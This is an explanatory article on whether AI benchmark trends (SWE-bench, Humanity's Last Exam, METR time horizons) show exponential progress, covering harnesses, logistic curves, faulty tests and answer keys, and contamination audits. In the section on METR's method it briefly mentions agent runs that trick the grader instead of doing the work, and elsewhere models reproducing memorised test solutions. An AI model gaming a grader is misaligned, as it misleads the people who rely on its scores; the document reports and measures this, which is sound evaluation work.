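# Do coding and machine-learning benchmarks show exponential progress, and does real work follow?

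## What a benchmark trend line shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or small machine-learning projects. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code to produce more of both. Developers release new models every few months and publish their benchmark scores, so anyone can plot scores against release dates. Such charts have become standard evidence of how fast AI is improving, and the best known shows exponential growth. Researchers disagree about how far it applies to ordinary work. They dispute both whether benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do at a given date and whether they overstate how fast that ability grows.

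### From one task to a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the format that many of today's coding benchmarks use. It pairs bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from twelve popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, with the changes each project's developers made in response. On average, an issue was 195 words long, a project had 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' solution changed about 33 of those lines.

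For example, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind. The task is to make vuls, an open-source program that scans computers for security flaws, list the applications on a Mac. The model gets a written instruction and a copy of the code as it stood before the human developers did this work. It doesn't get their solution or the tests that will decide the result.

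A model alone only produces text. During a test, software called a harness gives it tools, memory and a budget. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. A model working this way is called an agent. The agent searches the files, edits some of them and tries out its changes until it submits its work or reaches this benchmark's 50-minute limit. The result is a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

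A grader is the program or person that decides whether a piece of work passes. Here it is a program that applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and succeed on the human solution, so they check that the new feature works. The "pass-to-pass" tests succeeded before and must still succeed, so they catch damage elsewhere. The patch must pass every test in both groups, so a partial fix counts the same as no valid patch at all (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

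One hidden test in the vuls task concerns an application at Sample.app whose name fields are unreadable, and it requires the answer "Sample". The original instruction did not mention dropping the ".app". Agents reported "Sample.app" or passed on an error text, and every run failed. Dan and colleagues then added the missing rule to the instruction, and all five systems they ran on the new version passed the unchanged tests. The earlier failures had come from the wording of the task rather than a limit of the agents.

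The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks a model resolves. When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of its 2,294 tasks. Dan and colleagues tested eleven systems on the 642 tasks of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest system scored 87.2%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the rise from 2% to 99% doesn't measure progress on a single scale.

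Each score also varies by chance. With n tasks and a pass rate p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 1.2 percentage points for 642 tasks and a pass rate of 90%. Repeating a run can change the score by more than that. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran one unchanged setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, and the results differed by up to 6 points.

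The harness also affects scores, by widely varying amounts. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Dan and colleagues ran three other models in three harnesses each and found smaller gaps between the best and worst harness, less than 2 points for two of the models and 7.5 points for the third. Success rates also rose when Anthropic loosened only the limits on computing resources and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. A score therefore reflects a model in a particular harness with particular settings, but most charts label each point with only the model's name. If harnesses improve along with the models, some of the rise in the chart comes from the harnesses.

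### From scores to a trend line

To draw a trend line, an analyst plots each model's benchmark result against its release date and fits a line through the points. Many analysts include only frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, because small, cheap models would pull the line down even though the best available model had not become any worse.

Linear growth adds the same amount each period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80. S-shaped growth starts out much like exponential growth, becomes almost linear in the middle, and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

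The doubling time D is the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. A quantity that starts at A has, after t days, the value

y = A × 2^(t/D)

Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives log₂ y = log₂ A + t/D, which is a straight line with slope 1/D. A logarithmic axis places numbers according to their logarithms, so the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 50 to 100. Every exponential is therefore a straight line on this axis, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

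The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. It plots each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date and estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

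A quantity that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, or a yearly factor of 3.6. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days and the yearly factor is 6.9; for models since 2024, they are 89 days and 17. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts METR's older figure of "7 months" into a yearly factor of 3.3. That is correct for seven months, but 196 days is closer to six and a half. Over five years, a doubling time of seven months gives about 380-fold growth, while 196 days gives more than 600-fold.

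### Why percentages bend

A percentage score cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100% and often levels off sooner. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

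The usual description of such a course is the logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

in which p is the success rate, t₀ the date when it crosses 50%, and k a number that sets the steepness. The odds of success are p/(1−p). Their natural logarithm, ln(p/(1−p)), is the log-odds, and for a logistic curve it equals k(t − t₀), again a straight line. An invented benchmark on which the odds triple every year runs as follows:

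| Year | Odds of success | Success rate | Gain in points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | | −2.2 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3.3 |

Growth in the success rate speeds up until year 2 and slows after year 3, while the log-odds rise by 1.1 every year. Neither scale has natural units, since, as *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues, whoever builds a test decides how many easy and hard tasks to include. On the same curve, the success rates in the three years before year 0 are 0.4%, 1.2% and 3.6%. The rate roughly triples each year, so an observer with only those years of data could not tell the curve from an exponential.

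One objection to METR's chart starts from this early resemblance. A time horizon has no maximum, so unlike a percentage it can in principle grow exponentially without end, but that doesn't mean it will. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for fifteen frontier models, the latest from November 2025, and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They claimed only that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, and they conceded that data alone cannot rule out either.

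Newer models have since exceeded that particular curve. In the data available at the time, OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025) was at 94 minutes, xAI's Grok 4 (July) at 109, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August) at 138. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling where it is steepest, so doubling the figures from around that point puts the ceiling at roughly three to five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is 12 hours. That estimate is very noisy, and Lee gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is at or above the supposed ceiling.

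Ge and colleagues' broader argument does not depend on the date. They also treat ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the newer practice of training models to work through a problem step by step before they answer. As the first curve flattens, the second climbs, and their product can keep looking exponential as long as new techniques keep arriving. Extending METR's straight line into the future therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding new techniques. They may well do so, given the record of the past decade, but a straight line so far does not guarantee it.

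### A gap in level and a gap in slope

Even if a benchmark trend line continues as drawn, it can mislead about real work. Benchmark results may exceed results on the job by a constant factor (a gap in level), or ability on the job may grow more slowly (a gap in slope).

Suppose that AI systems today complete one-hour tasks on a benchmark, and that this length doubles every six months. With a pure level gap, they might complete only 15-minute tasks at work, but that length also doubles every six months. The two lines are parallel on a logarithmic axis, and work stays one year behind the benchmark because going from 15 minutes to one hour takes two doublings. With a pure slope gap, the systems also complete one-hour tasks at work today, but that length doubles only every twelve months, so the lines start together and spread apart. The table gives the years from today until each line reaches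 a given task length.

| Task length | On the benchmark | At work, with the level gap | At work, with the slope gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 32 hours | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 1,024 hours | 5 | 6 | 10 |

Two years from now, both versions of work reach four hours, while the benchmark reaches sixteen. An analyst who compared work with the benchmark only then would find a fourfold gap but could not tell which kind of gap it was, even though the two versions' forecasts for 1,024-hour tasks differ by four years.

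If a benchmark overstates ability by a constant factor c, every milestone arrives D × log₂ c later than forecast, where D is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 196 days, a tenfold overstatement means a delay of about 21 months. This is why Kwa and colleagues say their long-range prediction holds even if their absolute measurements are off by a factor of ten. They also trust the slope more than any one model's value, because a batch of tasks that is too easy raises the estimates for all models together. That reasoning covers errors within their set of tasks, but not the possibility that work outside the set improves at a different rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites a precedent from manufacturing, where costs fall predictably as production grows, but more slowly for wind turbines than for transistors.

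METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tried to measure both gaps on one benchmark. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes, also called pull requests or PRs) written by AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. After an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency, their approval rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap in level is well supported. The approval rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but that estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 5.5. Among record-setting models alone, the difference in yearly growth was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is very weak evidence of a gap.

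Comparing slopes in percentage points can also mislead. Suppose maintainers always accept half of what the grader passes. If the grader's pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, the maintainers' acceptance rate rises from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15 points against 30. The ratio between the two rates stays the same, and their lines would be parallel on a logarithmic axis. Some or all of the slower rise that METR measured could therefore result from plotting the difference in level between the two rates on a linear axis.

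## Percentage scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench

Two of the most cited benchmarks report scores as simple percentages. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests expert knowledge, and SWE-bench, with its successors SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, tests programming. On each, the best models went from low scores to high ones within about three years, and the curves look like sudden leaps. They look that way partly because of the percentage scale, partly because of how the builders chose the questions, and partly because of mistakes in the answer keys and tests.

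### Why steady progress looks like a leap

A benchmark score can follow an S-shaped curve even when models improve at a steady pace. For example, a benchmark might have a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones, and many in between. If a model can answer every question up to some level of difficulty and none above it, its score is the share of questions up to that level. If each new model raises the level by the same amount, the score rises slowly at first because there are few very easy questions, then quickly through the many questions of medium difficulty, and slowly again among the few hardest.

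For the logistic curve of the previous section, the speed at which the score p grows is

dp/dt = k × p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.09 at a score of 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 again at 90%. For the same k, a score therefore rises almost three times as fast at 50% as at 10%. Someone who watches a score climb from 10% to 50% sees the yearly gains grow and may conclude that AI is accelerating, even if k has stayed the same.

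The steepness k also depends on how fast the models improve and how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If the same questions spanned half the range of difficulty, k would double and scores would rise from low to high in half the time. So we can't tell from a steep curve alone whether the models improved quickly or the questions were close in difficulty.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and the rest range from physics and medicine to the humanities. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. About 14% of the questions need an image, so many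 published results cover only the text questions. A quarter of all the questions are multiple choice, and the others require a short exact answer. An AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades each response by comparing it with the answer key.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to contain questions that the models of the day could not answer. Before any human reviewed a submission, they ran it through leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An exact-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then cut the pool down to the final set.

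So in up to 81% of the attempts, at least one model correctly answered a question that an expert had written to defeat it. The models of 2024 would have done quite well on a test made from all 70,000. HLE kept only the remainder, so the first scores were bound to be low. If the multiple-choice questions had five options each, blind guessing on them would earn a little under 5% overall, more than the 2.7% scored by the weakest model on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small movements near zero, since a model that failed a question once during the filtering may get it right by luck on the next try.

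On the text questions, the best score in early 2025 was 13.4%, from o3-mini in its "high" setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% in September 2026, a 4.6-fold rise in about 20 months. An exponential with a doubling time of nine months would match both scores, but it would pass 100% in the spring of 2027, so the score could not follow it for much longer even if models kept improving as before.

In log-odds, the score rose from −1.87 to +0.46, a gain of 2.33. The odds of a correct answer grew about tenfold, from roughly 1:6.5 to 1.6:1. The rise is similar on the full set, which includes images. All the models that CAIS and Scale AI measured at the initial publication scored below 10%, and the top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is now 54.8% (±1.9 points), a rise of at least 2.4 in log-odds.

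These figures show that models improved greatly on difficult closed questions, by far more than sampling error could explain. They don't show that ability grew tenfold, because the odds of a correct answer depend on which questions the builders included. Two scores also can't show the shape of the path between them, and adding one more is not enough to settle it. Lee gives a third score, 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1, the leading model in early April 2026. Steady growth in log-odds between the two end points predicts 45% for that date, steady growth in percentage points 48%, and exponential growth 40%, so the log-odds line fits best. But if the third score is dated six weeks earlier, a normal delay between a model's release and an article about it, the predictions drop to 41%, 44% and 35%, and steady growth in percentage points fits best.

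Scale Labs says that high accuracy on HLE is a sign of expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also keeps questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and human reviewers have to find them among questions that few people can answer.

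Estimates of the share of wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) vary. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and HLE's organisers partly replicated that finding.

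The most thorough check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole exam. The team had outside experts examine each question, answer and explanation. They also had several leading models attempt each question eight times to see whether the answers agreed with the key. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up almost three quarters of the exam, but their answers were not necessarily wrong. Some repairs added missing assumptions or corrected faulty notation. The team attempted repairs only in fields where experts can settle what is correct, so a question in another field could be marked uncertain for lack of a clear standard.

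Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the cleaned exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose text or answer had been wrong. If those corrections produced the entire overall gain, they affected between a sixth and a third of the questions, consistent with the other estimates. One reason for caution is that models took part in the checking. Human experts made the final decisions, but a procedure that focuses most on questions where models disagree with the answer key will find more errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them. Another reason is that Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models.

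Some answer keys are wrong, so even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. If p is a model's score and c is the share of questions on which a correct answer is marked correct, the model's success rate on those questions is p/c. The table applies this correction to the text-only scores.

| Ceiling | Early 2025 | September 2026 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.4% | 61.4% | 2.33 |
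| 85% | 15.8% | 72.2% | 2.63 |
| 75% | 17.9% | 81.9% | 3.03 |

With a lower ceiling, the same scores imply faster progress on the sound questions and leave less room for improvement. If the ceiling is 75%, models already earn four fifths of the points they legitimately can, and the raw score will soon flatten even if the models keep improving. Scale Labs also expects this, and describes HLE-Rolling, a version that CAIS updates continually, as an alternative for researchers once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". The September 2026 release of HLE-Rolling corrected errors, which raises scores, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which lowers them. A trend line across both versions would mix the effects of these changes with the models' progress.

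### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench scores also began near zero, even though Jimenez and colleagues didn't select tasks that models had failed. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from the twelve projects and kept those that the developers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests and kept only the cases with at least one fail-to-pass test, which left the 2,294 tasks.

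Claude 2's score of 1.96% depended heavily on the setup. The model was given the issue and files selected by a keyword search, and had to write the patch in one attempt, without running as an agent. With the search set to return up to 27,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), it found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, the score rose to 4.8%, and when they also removed most of the irrelevant code, it rose to 5.9%. That raised the log-odds from −3.9 to −2.8 with no change in the model. Later scores come from agents that find the files themselves, so the early gains on any SWE-bench chart are partly due to the introduction of agent harnesses.

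Some of the tasks were also unfair. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned, and others failed for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as the version of Python on the machine. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 tasks, selected after software engineers reviewed 1,699, with three engineers reviewing each task. Removing impossible tasks raises every model's percentage, so a line that joins scores on the original to scores on Verified includes a jump that doesn't come from better models.

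SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Progress normally slows near the top of an S-curve, but about a fifth of the tasks were still unsolved, and the benchmark's developers wanted to know what was in them.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The auditors judged 59.4% of these tasks to have serious faults in the tests or the description.

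The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, came from a pull request that fixed three issues. The description given to the model covers only one, but the tests check all three.

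The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model found hard, and is weak evidence about the other 362. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest attempt could pass those 82, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and the best models would have nearly reached it. The recent rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds measured against a ceiling of 100%, but 1.25 measured against 83.6%. The models may therefore have been improving at a healthy rate while the ceiling made their progress look slow, although an estimate this close to the ceiling changes a lot if even a few of the 82 tasks turn out to be solvable.

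GPT-5.2 nevertheless passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as nearly impossible, which worried the auditors. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named edit_only that isn't in the task description. The model mentioned this parameter in its written reasoning and placed it in about the right version of Django. It had evidently learned about the change from release notes or similar text. This is contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. All the projects in SWE-bench and their fixes are public.

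To look for more memorization, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the solution and tried different ways of getting the other model to reproduce details from memory. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash returned the new line of code and text from the description when given only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

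Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others. In the GPT-5.2 example, the model received a hint that nearly states the solution, and a good programmer could have used it to write much the same patch without having seen the original. OpenAI also chose its published examples by hand and didn't say on what share of tasks each model showed strong signs of contamination. So the audit shows that contamination exists, but not how many points it adds to scores. As a rough scale, the 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the entire gain of the preceding six months.

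OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The research institute Epoch AI still has a page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, but now labels it "Flawed". Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks. It made a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026, so scores from before and after that month are not directly comparable.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

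In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer, and signs of contamination were rarer and milder. No model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

This time the auditors screened every task. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each of these inside the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the broken share at "~30%" and withdrew its recommendation about five months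 after making it.

These numbers suggest that models can pass some broken tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, but a model that scored 80.3% passed 587, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks the engineers considered broken. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 were.

Part of the explanation is that some faults make a task easier. The engineers' most common complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark was that the tests checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents saw this as the main problem in only 4.1%. Models may also guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or remember it. The audit of Verified could hardly have found tests that check too little, because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. A task with weak tests is one that models tend to pass. The earlier audit therefore puts a number on the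 faults that lower scores and none on those that raise them. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept the patches that pass is a further matter, which a later section takes up.)

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on Dan and colleagues' repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, so the benchmark is of little use for testing the best models once its faults are fixed. Faulty tests seem to have caused most of the failures that earlier charts counted against the strongest models. OpenAI and Alibaba both have a commercial interest in findings that attribute their models' failures to the benchmark. However, the Pylint and SymPy cases are public, and anyone who can read Python can check them.

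### How each fault bends a curve

The faults in these benchmarks affect weak and strong models differently, so they change the shape of a trend line as well as shifting it up or down.

| Fault | Effect on scores | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys, overly strict tests, unstated requirements | Lowers them | Growth flattens early, below 100% |
| Tests that check too little | Raises them | Weaker models collect these points early, so later growth looks smaller |
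| Contamination | Raises them | Growth looks faster if newer models have seen more of the test |
| Selection of questions that current models fail | Lowers the first scores | The rise looks steeper at the start |

Overly strict tests barely lower scores when models can solve few tasks. If a fifth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, a model that can solve 4% of the sound tasks loses less than one point, while a model that can solve 95% loses 19. This is why nobody paid much attention to the faults in SWE-bench while scores were low, and why audits come at the end of a benchmark's life.

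Growing contamination makes progress look faster than it is. A model might solve 50% of the tasks with no prior exposure, and its successor a year later might solve 60% without memorized answers. If the successor has also memorized the answers to a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise fail, it scores 70%. The measured gain is then 20 points, twice the real gain.

Some evidence suggests that exposure grew. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of that year. Claude 2 solved 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones, and most other models also showed no clear advantage on the older tasks. By 2026, the solutions had been online for years, along with many discussions of the benchmark, and all three models in OpenAI's test reproduced parts of the solutions. However, the two checks used different methods, and the 2023 check could have missed a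 modest effect because success rates were under 5%.

HLE is public too. Its organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, and they keep a private set of similar questions. A model that did much better on the public questions than on the private ones would probably have seen the public ones in training. But Scale Labs says it doesn't report scores on the private set, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

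### New tests begin where current models fail

When a benchmark saturates, researchers build a harder one. Lee gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, lead author of MMLU, who later co-authored HLE, where the best model initially scored 13.4%. SWE-bench Pro likewise replaced SWE-bench Verified, with scores starting at 23.3% when those on Verified were near 75%.

Benchmark builders have a good reason to write questions just beyond current models, since a test that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between them. But on charts that show many benchmarks together, each line then starts near the bottom and rises steeply, so AI seems to go from incompetent to expert over and over again. The lines start low because the builders chose questions that current models mostly fail. Even if progress became very slow, they could still choose such questions, and the next line would also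 start near the bottom.

The time a score takes to approach the maximum is more informative, but it also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. On the raw scores, SWE-bench Pro rose by 2.6 in log-odds in eight months, and HLE by 2.33 in twenty. Pro's rate is almost three times HLE's, which could reflect faster improvement at programming than at answering expert questions, but could equally come from Pro's tasks being more alike in difficulty, from better harnesses or from faults in either test. To compare the two rates, researchers have to place both benchmarks on a common scale, which is the purpose of capability indices.

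HLE's builders rejected questions that particular models could answer, so the exam reflects those models' weaknesses. A later model gains points just by having different weaknesses. SWE-bench's builders kept only tasks with working tests, which left many small, well-documented fixes in popular projects. Neither benchmark is a random sample of what an expert or a programmer does, so a rise from 13% to 61% does not directly measure the share of an expert's work that a model could take over.

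### The successors

No coding test has clearly taken Verified's place. CAIS still charts SWE-bench Pro scores on its dashboard. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS staff first reproduced OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 to validate their setup, fixed several problems in the testing software, and documented the hardware because it can affect the scores. These steps make the scores on the CAIS chart more comparable with one another, but they don't fix the problems with the tasks themselves.

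Terminal-Bench gives an agent a job to finish at a computer's command line, such as building a program or configuring a server. People wrote its tasks, solutions and tests for this purpose, which avoids a weakness that OpenAI identified in the SWE-bench family, where developers had written the tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. The tradeoff is that version 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, and a small gap between two leading models could easily be due to chance.

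After its second audit, OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. In its earlier audit, it had cited GDPval, its own set of tasks from various professions, as an example. Experts write those tasks in private, which reduces contamination, and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole, which avoids tests that are too strict or too weak. OpenAI concedes that this takes far more resources than running a project's existing tests. It also loses the main attraction of SWE-bench, that anyone could collect thousands of tasks from GitHub and grade them automatically.

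## Measuring difficulty in human working time

A benchmark's percentage score depends on how many easy and hard tasks its builders included. METR's time horizon is meant to avoid this by measuring each task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

Human working time is a useful measure of difficulty only if the tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Kwa and colleagues found that they mostly are. The logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate from task to task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this is because agents seem to struggle more with stringing together many actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. A comparison of failed runs by two OpenAI models fits this explanation. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already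 failed in 12 of 31 runs, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often (16 runs against 8), although the tasks it failed were harder.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

The 2025 version of the test has 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST, a varied set of software jobs, supplied 97 that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, which all count as eight hours long. METR wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), especially for this test. Each is a single step of a programmer's work and takes 1 to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

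| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster |

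The very short tasks are included to measure older models. Models from before 2023 could do little that takes a person more than a minute, and if a model fails every task, the results show only that its level is low. As for longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues say that a task has to take about an hour before it could be a paid project on its own.

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to work as quickly as possible. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

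A task's official time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic scale because it counts someone who takes twice as long and someone who takes half as long as equally far from the middle.

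Failed attempts don't count towards the time, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that accounting for the failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. METR had no usable human attempts for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated those times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample.

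### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a harness for the model using a small set of practice tasks. They run the agent six times on each task in the main set (eight times in the 2025 paper), with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Software and staff check for runs in which the agent tricked the grader instead of doing the work, and human reviewers decide whether to change the results of those runs.

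Every run counts as a pass or a failure. Some tasks have only these two outcomes. Others produce a score, such as how much faster a program runs, and the agent passes if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The next step is to fit a curve to these results. If t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

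p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

in which h is the 50% time horizon and b sets the steepness. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. In log-odds, the formula becomes

ln(p/(1−p)) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t)

so each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds by b. A computer searches for the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Kwa and colleagues also reduce the weight of tasks that closely resemble each other. In a family of n related tasks, each has a weight of 1/√n, so four variants of one problem count as much as two unrelated tasks.

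In this invented example, models A, B and C each make eight attempts at each of six tasks. The table shows each model's number of passes on each task, the share of its 48 attempts that passed, and the horizon from its fitted curve.

| | 1 min | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min | 1,024 min | Share passed | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 32 min |
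| Model B | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% | 135 min |
| Model C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 81% | 519 min |

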